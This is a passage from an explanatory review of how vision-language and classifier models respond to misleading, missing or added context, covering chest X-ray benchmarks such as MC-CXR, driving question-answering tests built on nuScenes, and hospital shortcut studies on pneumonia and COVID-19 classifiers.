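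Earlier reports can mislead too. In a case from *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a radiologist interpreted calcium deposits in a woman's breast as benign in 2015. Five years later, another radiologist found them suspicious, and a biopsy showed an early cancer. *Let us talk about mistakes* advises radiologists to form their own interpretation before they read anyone else's. Berbaum's result suggests that if they also waited to read the patient's history, they would lose much of its benefit. An earlier report differs from a history because it states a conclusion, which is easier to copy than a symptom.

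### How MC-CXR pairs true and false context

Lee and colleagues built the matched pairs of MC-CXR from 240 cases in a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. For each case, a radiologist confirmed one target finding and picked a second that was plausible but wrong. All the misleading context for that case pointed towards the wrong finding, as far as its form allowed.

| Source | Reliable version | Misleading version |
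|---|---|---|
| Indication | The original | Rewritten to suggest the wrong finding |
| Earlier report | The patient's own | Rewritten in the same way |
| Preliminary note | Based on the current report | Rewritten in the same way |
| Earlier X-ray | The patient's own | Another patient's, with the wrong finding |
| Arrow on the image | Points at the finding | Points elsewhere |

The rewritten texts keep other details, such as the side of the body and the severity. There are 11 conditions, including one with the image alone. Nine conditions use all 240 cases, the one with reliable arrows uses 163, and the one with misleading arrows uses 199, which makes 2,522 instances in total. The researchers tested five general open models, two open models for medical images, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

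Besides the switch-to-wrong rate (the share of initially correct answers that became wrong with context), they computed a context-aligned error rate, which measures how many of those switches went where the misleading context pointed:

$$\text{context-aligned error rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers that name the suggested finding}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of the 240 cases right from the image alone. With misleading notes, it gets 45 of those 60 wrong and names the suggested finding in 36 of those errors. Its switch-to-wrong rate is 45/60, or 75%, and its context-aligned error rate is 36/45, or 80%. With another patient's X-ray, it gets 24 of the 60 wrong and names the suggested finding in 4, so the rates are 40% and 17%. The misleading notes led the model towards a particular wrong answer, while the other patient's X-ray mostly caused errors unrelated to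 the suggested finding.

### Switches with true and false context

The real results, averaged over the ten models, look much like the example.

| Source | Switches, reliable | Switches, misleading | Misleading switches to the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
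| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The column for misleading context alone overstates the harm that false information does. Adding another patient's X-ray made 35.7% of correct answers wrong, but adding the patient's own earlier X-ray made 29.2% wrong, only 6.5 points fewer. Models may handle two images badly, or answer about the older one. The difference between false and true context is larger for the two text sources, at 14 points for the indication and 33 for the earlier report, so they give the best evidence that false content, rather than extra input of any kind, changed the answer.

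The difference is largest for the preliminary note, at 65 points, but this note isn't a fair example of ordinary context. A radiologist wrote the reliable version from the report on the current X-ray, so it contains the answer. A model that copied the note without using the image would do very well with the reliable version and fail with the misleading one. For this reason, Lee and colleagues treat the reliable note as a reference condition.

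"Reliable" is also a loose term for the other sources. An earlier report is genuine, but it describes the patient as they were then, and Lee and colleagues didn't check that it points to today's finding. Some of the 12 possible answers also overlap. Pneumonia often appears as consolidation, which is a lung opacity. So when a model switches its answer under reliable context, it may be unstable, but it may also be responding reasonably to an old report or moving to a related label.

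### Why text pulled harder than pictures

Across all models combined, 713 of 956 switches under misleading text (74.6%) were to the suggested finding, compared with 78 of 443 (17.6%) under misleading pictures. The share was higher for text in every model. Without the preliminary notes, the combined share for text was still 65.3%.

The gap between the effects of text and visual cues doesn't establish that models give more weight to text than to images, because the text is much more specific. For example, a sentence can name pulmonary edema, whereas an arrow only marks a place. Another patient's X-ray can suggest edema only if the model recognises it, and from the image alone the ten models picked the right finding in 24% of cases on average. A second radiologist checked 51 cases and agreed that the misleading indications and earlier reports implied the wrong finding in all of them, but nobody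 ran a similar check on the visual cues. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that weaker visual cues may explain part of the gap.

A model that switched its answer by picking at random among the other 11 labels would choose the suggested finding 9% of the time. The radiologist chose findings that were plausible for the image, so models might confuse them with the correct one more often than that even without misleading context. Measuring how often switches under reliable context land on the same finding would control for this, but Lee and colleagues compute this rate only for misleading context.

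### Correct answers by luck

From the image alone, Llama-3.2-11B had an accuracy of 8.3%, the same as guessing among 12 labels. The best model, NV-Reason-CXR-3B, scored 35.8%. The switch-to-wrong rate counts only cases a model got right from the image alone, so it is based on just 20 cases for Llama and 86 for NV-Reason. With 20 cases, a 50% rate has a margin of error of about 22 points.

Some of those correct answers must also be lucky guesses. As a rough illustration, suppose a model either recognises the finding or guesses evenly among all 12 labels. At 30% accuracy, it would recognise about 24% of the findings and guess another 6% correctly. A fifth of its correct answers would then be guesses, which almost any change to the input could overturn. At 9% accuracy, nearly all would be guesses, so the model's switch-to-wrong rate is little evidence of how it weighs an X-ray against a note.

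Leaving out the three models below 20% accuracy barely changes the gap between text and pictures, which falls from 57.0 to 55.9 points. This check doesn't remove lucky guesses by the other models. Errors in the answer key could also affect the results. In the sample of 51 cases, the second radiologist confirmed the target finding in 43, was unsure about six and had concerns about two.

### What models gain from reliable context

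The accuracy figures show what models gain when context is right, because they cover all 240 cases, including those the model first got wrong. These are averages over the ten models, calculated from the published results for each. (Arrows are missing because they cover fewer cases.)

| Context | Reliable | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| None (image alone) | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Indication | 29.9% | 18.2% |
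| Earlier report | 33.2% | 13.3% |
| Preliminary note | 66.2% | 9.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Adding reliable indications made 31.3% of correct answers wrong but still raised accuracy by 6 points, so it must have corrected more answers than it spoiled. Adding the patient's earlier X-ray, which radiologists routinely compare with the new one, did not improve accuracy.

These figures also give a rough idea of how often text can be wrong before it does more harm than good. If a share $w$ of the indications mislead, average accuracy is

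$$29.9 - (29.9 - 18.2)\,w$$

percent, which stays above 23.7% as long as $w$ is below about 53%. For earlier reports, the limit is about 48%. The limits are this high mainly because the models read X-rays so poorly. A better reader would have less to gain from a true report and more to lose from a false one. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't in a hospital.

Misleading notes lowered the two medical models' average accuracy from 33.8% to 16.3%. This 17.5-point drop was the largest of any group, and Lee and colleagues conclude that specialist training doesn't protect against false text. But the medical models also started with the highest accuracy and kept the largest share of it, 48%, compared with 41% for the three commercial models and 31% for the general open ones.

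### When following the note is reasonable

Following the clinical note may be a reasonable policy even when some notes are misleading. If a model gets 30% of cases right from the image alone, and 90% of a hospital's preliminary notes are correct, the model would get 90% right by always copying the note. On MC-CXR's misleading notes, the same policy gives a switch-to-wrong rate of 100%, the worst possible score. A model could do better by following the note unless the image is clear, but the published rates don't show whether models switched less often when they were more confident in their image-based answers.

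The test's instructions ask for the most likely finding and don't mention that the context might be wrong. Models can answer only with a letter, so they can't report that the note and the X-ray disagree, as a radiologist should. The commercial models also ran with minimal reasoning effort.

Lee and colleagues tried other instructions on GPT-5.5, using the 73 cases it had got right from the image alone. Calling the image the primary evidence made no clear difference. Telling the model to prefer the image whenever the context disagrees reduced switches from 56 to 30 of the 73 under misleading notes, and from 40 to 27 under misleading earlier reports. So part of the effect comes from how the model interprets its task. But the researchers didn't test this instruction with reliable context, so it's unclear whether it helped the model detect wrong text or made it rely less on all text, losing some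 of the gain from true reports.

### Clues in medical exam questions

MC-CXR adds misleading context on purpose, but ordinary medical tests contain helpful context that their designers may not have intended. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such helpful context in six collections of multiple-choice questions with images. Thirteen open-model configurations averaged 62.6% with the whole question, 54.0% without the image, and 43.8% with only the image and the answer options. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

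The researchers used GPT-5.4 and its smaller version to screen 13,940 images for clues. They flagged 5,645 images for text, 4,970 for added markings such as arrows, 2,642 for visible context such as demographic features, and 955 for devices or treatment materials. Few of these clues revealed the answer. Of 1,347 candidate cases with a device or treatment material, nine clearly revealed it, for example by showing that doctors had already treated the disease, and 48 were borderline. Visible text revealed or strongly suggested the answer in 65 cases.

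Wang and colleagues then edited the markings out of 200 images and ran 16 model configurations on both versions. Without the markings, accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points for the Qwen3.5 models and 1.2 for the GPT models, but rose by 0.2 for MedGemma, a family of medical models. Models often mentioned an arrow in their explanations even when they could answer correctly without it. The wording of the answer options had a larger effect. In 306 questions where the correct option was conspicuously long or specific, making the options more alike lowered accuracy by 6.6 points.

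The experiment closest to MC-CXR used 302 questions that mention details such as the patient's ethnicity, occupation, travel, housing or drug use. The researchers deleted these details or made them neutral, but kept the image, the options, the correct answer and the core medical content. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points across 17 configurations, a figure calculated from the published averages for each model family. The Qwen3.5 models lost 1.3 points, and the other families hardly changed.

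The effect is small partly because of how Wang and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those where they could neutralise a detail without changing the medical content, so the experiment leaves out the details that matter most to a diagnosis. It shows that models rarely needed the dispensable details, but provides little evidence about whether they use a relevant history well.

Wang and colleagues selected and repaired 1,000 questions from three of the collections to make a stricter test, MedQA-MM. Without images, models got 5.2% of these right. Random guessing gets 20% on one of the source collections, so the selection probably favoured questions whose text misleads models, as well as removing helpful clues. With images, models scored 26.6% on the full questions and 28.5% when they saw only the image and the options. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 300 wrong answers and judged that in 32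 of them the model had followed the question text against decisive evidence in the image. Medical experts agreed with its judgement on 92 of the 100 cases they checked.

### Diagnostic details and stereotypes

Some personal details are evidence about a disease. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is tuberculosis in 2% of a clinic's patients, but in 20% of those who recently lived where the disease is common. A model that knows where a patient has lived should use that information. If it assumes the 20% risk for everyone of a certain ethnicity, including people who have never left the city, it is using a stereotype. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* describes the same error in radiologists and calls it attribution bias.

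Ethnicity might still predict tuberculosis in that clinic if many patients from one group had recently arrived from such a region. But it would be a proxy for exposure, and a poor one once the clinic knows each patient's history. A model could also learn too strong a link between background and diagnosis from exam questions, because question writers have reason to mention a patient's background when it hints at the answer. A detail may therefore appear with a diagnosis more often in exams than among patients.

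Whether a model should use a detail therefore depends on the task as well as the type of detail. Wang and colleagues make the same point about devices and markings, which can be the finding that one question asks about but reveal the answer to another. An arrow marking an abnormality can help a model that assists a radiologist, but it can also spoil a test of whether the model can find the abnormality by itself.

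To look for harmful reliance, the researchers had GPT-5.4 identify which of the models' explanations used a detail that they later neutralised. They then counted how often a correct answer became wrong afterwards. This happened in 69 of 372 cases (18.5%) for race, ethnicity or origin, 15 of 74 (20.3%) for geography or migration, and 36 of 317 (11.4%) for substance use.

These percentages count only the answers that changed from right to wrong, so they can't be read as rates of stereotyping. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time whether or not the detail is there, it will be right the first time and wrong the second in $0.7 \times 0.3 = 21\%$ of repeated pairs, which is as high as any of the reported figures. The tiny average change in accuracy also suggests that about as many answers improved as got worse.

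Replacing a detail would be a better test than removing it. As in MC-CXR, researchers would give the model the same image and symptoms twice, but with two different ethnicities or travel histories. If its answers changed, they could compare the size of the change with how common the disease is in each group. They would need local figures, because the right weight for a detail differs between hospitals.

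## Driving tests with altered, missing or added context

A driving model gets context from its images, where the road layout and other road users help to identify each other. For example, parked cars help to tell the road from the sidewalk, and moving traffic can hint at what a broken signal would show. A driving VLM also gets context from text. The question often names a camera and gives an object's coordinates, and the prompt may add the car's speed or a list of nearby objects.

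Most of the tests below use nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore filmed by six cameras around the car. *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that chooses which camera views to give a model based on the type of question. It sends all six views for a question about the whole scene, but for a question about one object it sends only the views that show the object, to reduce noise. It selects earlier frames in a similar way.

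### Removing cars from street scenes

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, ran an early test of how much a model relies on other road users to recognize the road. They studied segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, sidewalk, car and so on. They erased one object from a photograph, filled the hole with an inpainting network, and checked whether the labels of the remaining pixels changed.

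They scored each class by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two cover together. If a predicted sidewalk and the true one each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. They counted a class as affected by a removal if its IoU rose or fell by more than a set threshold.

Removing cars affected the network's labelling of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, the network labelled part of the road as sidewalk once the car was gone. Shetty and colleagues argue that inpainting flaws can't explain these effects, because flaws would disturb every class, and most removals had little effect on most classes. Some of the effects are reasonable. Removing a plant affected the labelling of its pot in 50% of cases, often because an empty pot looks like a trash can.

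As a remedy, the researchers also trained the network on images with objects removed. The network had to label the remaining pixels as before, and it was penalised for reporting the removed object where it used to be. Removing objects at random lowered the average IoU over all classes from 0.377 to 0.320, because random selection often picked large objects such as beds and sofas, which are hard to paint over. Favouring objects that the network already labelled well, with the added penalty, raised the average to 0.385. After training with removals, context changes affected the labelling of the road in 9% of cases and the sidewalk in 14%.

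The researchers also compared the two networks on 258 unedited photographs with cars and 149 without.

| Network | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Trained with removals | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The remedy helped on photographs without cars, but both networks still did much worse on them than on those with cars. Missing cars may not explain the whole gap, since a photograph without cars may show a footpath or country lane that is hard to label anyway. It is fairer to compare the two networks on the same photographs without cars, where the remedy gains 0.04 for roads and 0.06 for sidewalks.

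In a smaller experiment with only cars, roads and sidewalks, the remedy lowered overall IoU from 0.774 to 0.742 when the training set included scenes with just one of the three. It raised IoU from 0.68 to 0.82 when every training scene had at least two.

### Answers without images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, went further and removed the whole image. Their test, DriveBench, has 19,200 camera frames and 20,498 questions, and they ran 12 VLMs on it in 17 settings. One setting uses clean images, 15 use damaged ones (fog, a dirty lens, failed cameras and so on), and one uses black images, which leaves the models only the text. Nearly all of the questions are the same 1,261 repeated across the settings. They cover what other road users are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do, and how the car is about to move.

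The text-only setting is more relevant here than fog and blur, which aren't context shifts. It removes the visual input but keeps the cues in the wording. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions. "Perception" questions are about how another road user is moving and have three options, while "behaviour" questions are about the car itself and have four.

| Model | Perception, clean | Perception, no image | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, no image |
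|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well on perception questions without an image as with one. People got 93.3% right with clean images. On open-ended questions about prediction and planning, GPT-4o scored about 95% as high without images as with them, with GPT-3.5 grading the answers.

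A model can answer a driving question without seeing the image partly by using the question's wording. If the question places a car in the middle of the front camera's view, "going ahead" is a sensible guess. Qwen2-VL-7B's blind answers varied with the camera and coordinates in the question.

A model can also score well without using the images if one answer is correct much more often than the others. In DriveLM-nuScenes, the dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, about 78.6% of the correct answers about the car's own movement are "going straight". A program that always gave this answer would score about 78.6% on these questions, beating a model that used the images and got 75% right. Xie and colleagues therefore resampled the questions to balance the answers.

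The correct answers for perception do not seem fully balanced. LLaVA-1.5 reportedly answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed. If it always did so, its score of 50% means that half the correct answers are still "going ahead". GPT-4o's 59% should then be compared with 50%, not with the 33% expected from random guessing.

The selection of questions may also have favoured models that answer without using the image. Xie and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single frame, reasoning that the frame must show enough to answer them. But GPT-4o did just as well on perception questions with black images, so its correct answers are weak evidence that a frame shows enough. It may have answered some of the selected questions from their wording alone.

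Low scores without images are hard to interpret as well. Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B fell below the guessing rate on perception because they either refused to answer or switched to one of the rarer options. Refusing is the right response to a black image, but DriveBench marks it wrong.

When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, for instance by saying it was a snowy day, models more often replied that the image didn't allow an answer. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by 19.6 points on average. LLaVA-1.5-13B barely changed, although it identified the damage in 80% of direct questions about motion blur and zoom blur.

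### The same question with and without the evidence

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) counts a refusal as correct when the evidence is missing. Its test, DriveAnswer, has 20,151 questions from 802 nuScenes scenes, each in two versions. The strong version includes the frames and camera views needed to answer, and the weak version withholds some of them. The remaining images are intact and often still show the object clearly. For example, a model may need earlier frames to tell whether a car is moving, and it should abstain without them.

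The main evaluation used 2,830 questions. The last column below covers only the questions the model answered correctly with the evidence. It gives the share of these on which the model abstained without the evidence, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right with evidence | Abstains without | Both | Abstains, if right with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 69.5% | 44.4% | 66% |
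| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 49.3% | 17.4% | 32% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 44.1% | 13.7% | 25% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 41.0% | 14.1% | 26% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 29.3% | 8.6% | 22% |

The last column is lower than the second for every model. The two would match if correct answers and abstentions were unrelated, so models abstained less often on the questions they could answer correctly. Some of their correct answers may have been guesses that didn't depend on the evidence. This is clearest for questions about motion. Qwen3-VL-8B got 83.2% of them right with the evidence but met both requirements on only 1.1%, because it nearly always answered even without the evidence.

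An answer can still be useful without full evidence, though. Suppose 80% of the cars in such frames are parked. "Stopped" is then a reasonable guess from a single frame, and a driver would use it. DriveAnswer counts it as a failure because the only correct response to the weak version is to abstain. That rule makes sense for a system that has to justify its answers, but a system that plans a route can use an 80% probability as long as it estimates that probability accurately.

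Nguyen and colleagues also asked models to mark where the evidence was. Gemma-4-12B met all the requirements, including correct boxes around every piece of evidence, on 21.6% of the questions.

Training on matched pairs raised the share of questions on which Gemma met both answering requirements from 44.4% to 81.2%, and Qwen's share from 17.4% to 82.9%. Gemma's rate of answering without evidence fell from 30.4% to 0.4%. Further training on locating the evidence raised the share of questions on which Gemma also had every box correct from 42.8% to 62.4%.

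The trained models may have learned to judge evidence, or only which questions come with too few frames or views. The input labels each image with its camera and time, so a model could abstain whenever a motion question came with one frame, regardless of what the frame showed. The researchers checked the test for shortcuts, but that check can't establish what the trained models learned. Training and testing both used nuScenes, so it isn't clear that the skill would carry over to other cars and cities.

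### Confidence when the view is poor

A model that reports its confidence can give an uncertain answer instead of a firm one or a refusal. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the answers are right. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models on four sets of driving questions, with clean images and with glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens. A model that sees less of an object should rely more on context and usually be less sure of its answer.

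One of their measures is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size $n_b$ of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

On questions from nuScenes, glare lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5% and raised its calibration error from 49.5% to 63.4%. If the model was overconfident in every group of answers used to calculate this error, its average confidence was its accuracy plus the error. Its confidence would then not have fallen with its accuracy, since it would have been 91.6% on clean images and 92.9% with glare.

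Confidence can also become less reliable when accuracy hardly changes. Mammen and colleagues measured how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones, where 50% is chance. On questions from French driving theory tests, motion blur lowered Gemma4-E4B's accuracy only from 55.2% to 53.3%. The uncertainty score was barely better than chance on clean images, at 55.1%, and fell to 49.6% with blur.

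They also tried a method that enhances the parts of an image a model attends to. It raised the accuracy of Alpamayo, a driving model from NVIDIA, by 7.4 points on clean theory-test images, but made the model's confidence less reliable. On the nuScenes questions, it lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B by 4.0 points.

### Object lists and motion summaries

Added context can help make up for a poor view. Yu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B text on the car's own speed and heading and a list of nearby objects, with each one's type and distance and often whether it was moving. They also drew boxes around the objects and wrote separate instructions for each type of question.

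| Input | Perception, multiple choice | Prediction | Planning, objects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.4 | 62.0 | 43.4 | 52.8 |
| Car's own motion | 70.4 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 56.9 |
| Also boxes and object list | 74.5 | 68.8 | 49.8 | 58.2 |
| Also instructions for each task | 96.9 | 85.4 | 52.0 | 67.4 |

The boxes and the list added only 1.3 points overall, and they lowered the score for planning around particular objects by 15 points. Most of the total gain came with the task instructions. Some of that gain may be due to answer length, because the prompt demanded long, detailed answers and Yu and colleagues found that longer answers tend to be graded higher. The abstract's claim of 96% accuracy under severe image damage seems to refer to a separate set of multiple-choice questions about the damage, not to the driving questions.

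The object list is also better context than a car would have, because it came from the dataset's annotations. Like the reliable preliminary notes in the X-ray test, it can contain the answer, since DriveBench's perception questions are about whether objects are moving and the list includes this for many of them.

In a real car, the list would have to come from a detector, which makes mistakes. The prompt stated that only the listed objects exist, so if the detector missed a pedestrian, the model would have to ignore that person even if they were clearly visible in the image. Detectors also miss more objects in unusual surroundings, so the list would be least complete in the scenes where it would help the VLM most.

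Other additions lowered the larger model's scores. Yu and colleagues marked the vanishing point, where the lines of the road appear to meet, to give the model a depth cue. Its overall score fell from 52.8 to 51.1, and its score for planning across the whole scene fell from 52.2 to 29.7. The same mark raised the overall score of a smaller version of the model from 40.6 to 45.8. The researchers suggest that the larger model relies more on its language knowledge, but they don't rule out a mistake in their own settings. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the larger model also scored lower with ten earlier frames (62.5) than with five (65.1).

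Some errors came from mixing up the camera views. The model reported a construction site in a rear view that showed none, and Yu and colleagues think it had seen construction in the front view. (The camera is the rear left in their caption but the rear right in the printed answer.) The model also mistook an advertising board at a bus stop for a street sign.

In *From Segments to Scenes*, Cannons, Alvar and colleagues (2026) added context computed by a program. One test used an object detector's output, but their main method summarises the car's own movement. A short program divides the drive into five-second segments and labels each one by fixed rules. For instance, a segment counts as "stopped" if the car is slower than 0.2 metres per second for more than half of it, and as a turn if a moving car's heading changes by more than 10 degrees.

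The test used 5,861 questions about 150 nuScenes videos, including questions about which of two manoeuvres came first. The figures are averages over seven tasks.

| Model | Frames only | With raw position data | With motion summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.2 | 56.2 | 63.8 |
| InternVL3-14B | 52.4 | 55.6 | 63.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 56.5 | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The raw data and the summary contain the same information about movement, but only the summary helped much. These models apparently couldn't work out from a list of positions that the car had turned. People scored 74.7.

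The summary uses the same labels as the questions, so it often comes close to giving the answer to questions about the car itself. A smaller model, InternVL3-8B, gained 13.0 points on those questions and 4.6 on questions about other vehicles. On five of the seven tasks, it did better with the summary alone than with the video frames alone. With only the question, it scored close to chance on many tasks, so the wording of this test reveals less about the answers than DriveBench's does.

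### Question answering and driving

All of these tests use recordings, so the model's answer never affects what happens next. In a moving car, a small steering error changes the next image, which can lead to a larger error or make the first one visible in time to correct it. The scores don't capture either effect. They also usually don't weight errors by the harm they would cause, so misjudging a parked car behind can count as much as misjudging a pedestrian ahead.

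Many questions also specify where the model should look. Yu and colleagues note that detection gets much worse without an object's exact location, which a real car would have to find for itself. Response time also matters, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in three seconds. Yu and colleagues' system took a few seconds per question, and the image enhancement that Mammen and colleagues tested added as much as three seconds on one dataset.

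A poor score doesn't show that a car would drive badly, either. The car may use the VLM only to explain its decisions, or have laser sensors and a separate braking system that catch what the VLM misses. DriveAnswer includes questions about driving decisions, but Nguyen and colleagues say these don't evaluate how a system drives. Cannons and colleagues likewise warn against using their scores to decide whether a system is ready for the road. Crash and service records provide more direct evidence of whether it is ready.

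## Evidence from hospitals and public roads

Unlike tests, where experimenters choose the shifts, records from hospitals and roads can show which shifts happen in practice and how much harm they do. But nobody controls what changes. A second hospital has different patients, scanners and labelling habits from the first, and a researcher who sees accuracy fall there can't undo these differences one at a time to find the cause. Some of the differences aren't recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits usually sort images by recorded categories, and so miss differences in the image signal that aren't in clinical logs.

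### Pneumonia classifiers in other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. They trained classifiers on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on images not used in training. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is how often a classifier scores an image with pneumonia higher than one without.

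| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai classifiers each did significantly worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate drop.

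The classifier trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had the highest Indiana score in the table, 0.815. Its apparent drop from 0.931, the largest of any classifier, reflects an unusually high score on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images. At either hospital alone, it did about as well as the classifier trained there. The pooled score is probably high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH.

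A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how much this matters. Pair every pooled test image that has pneumonia with every one that doesn't. In about 73% of the pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. In 18% both come from Mount Sinai, in 7% both come from NIH, and in 2% the hospitals are the other way round. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks Mount Sinai above NIH gets the first group right and ties on pairs from the same hospital, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. (Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.) If the classifier also separates the hospitals perfectly, but reads X-rays only as well as it does within each one, its AUC is

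$$0.73 \times 1 + 0.18 \times 0.805 + 0.07 \times 0.733 + 0.02 \times 0 \approx 0.93$$

This matches the pooled score. Most of the drop in Indiana therefore comes from an inflated starting score, and a buyer who had seen only the 0.931 would have greatly overestimated the model's performance.

A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right were a strong clue, but the network could also identify the hospital from most individual regions of an image.

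Zech and colleagues also drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied each hospital's pneumonia rate while keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the classifier scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on pooled images and 0.641 on images from Indiana. This suggests that a strong link between hospital and label can also make a classifier worse at reading lungs, although the confidence intervals of the two Indiana scores overlap.

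The reason the original rates differed so much is less clear. Most of the Mount Sinai images were bedside scans of patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's were all of outpatients. But the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from their reports also counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist had explicitly raised it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two hospitals used. Some of what the classifier learned about Mount Sinai may therefore have reflected this labelling rule rather than the patients.

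### COVID-19 labels that matched the source

Early in the pandemic, researchers often trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a classifier to see what it had learned. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from the NIH.

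The classifier did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Classifiers trained on the Valencia collection also did much worse on the other collection, even though Valencia's positive and negative images came from the same region, which made it seem safer for training. Simpler models had the same problem. Performance also dropped when a Valencia image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so mismatched labels are an unlikely explanation.

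DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays. Replacing the left or right marker on a negative image with one from a positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, apparently because patients in the two sources had been in different positions. These edits give stronger evidence of which cues affected the predictions than the drop in Valencia does.

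A good score at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts, however. Networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so if either predicts COVID-19 in both, it will raise both scores. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of the disease. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because they didn't measure how much of the remaining half came from shared shortcuts, and some of the lost half could have come from real signs that were harder to see in the new images.

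### When a portable scanner means a sicker patient

Unlike the COVID-19 markers, some cues have medical meaning. A patient X-rayed at the bedside with a portable scanner is often too ill to move, so it is reasonable to expect more pneumonia in these images. But this relationship depends on when a hospital uses the scanner.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. The 200 who are too ill to be moved get portable scans, and 40% of them have pneumonia. Of the other 800, 5% have it. A classifier trained there correctly learns that a portable scan means a 40% risk of pneumonia. A second hospital has the same mix of patients but uses portable scans for everyone to stop an infection from spreading. Portable scans there show pneumonia in 80 + 40 = 120 of the 1,000 patients, or 12%, but the classifier still starts from 40%, the stale prior described earlier.

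Mount Sinai's own scanners could have caused a similar problem. Its wards used portable Konica Minolta machines, while its emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. A network told the two departments apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of scanner predicted disease. That relation could be reversed at a hospital with Fujifilm machines on its wards. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in machines only after looking through the images by hand.

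Even if the relation held everywhere, it might not help much, because the doctor who ordered a bedside scan already knows the patient is very ill.

### Chest drains and surgical ink

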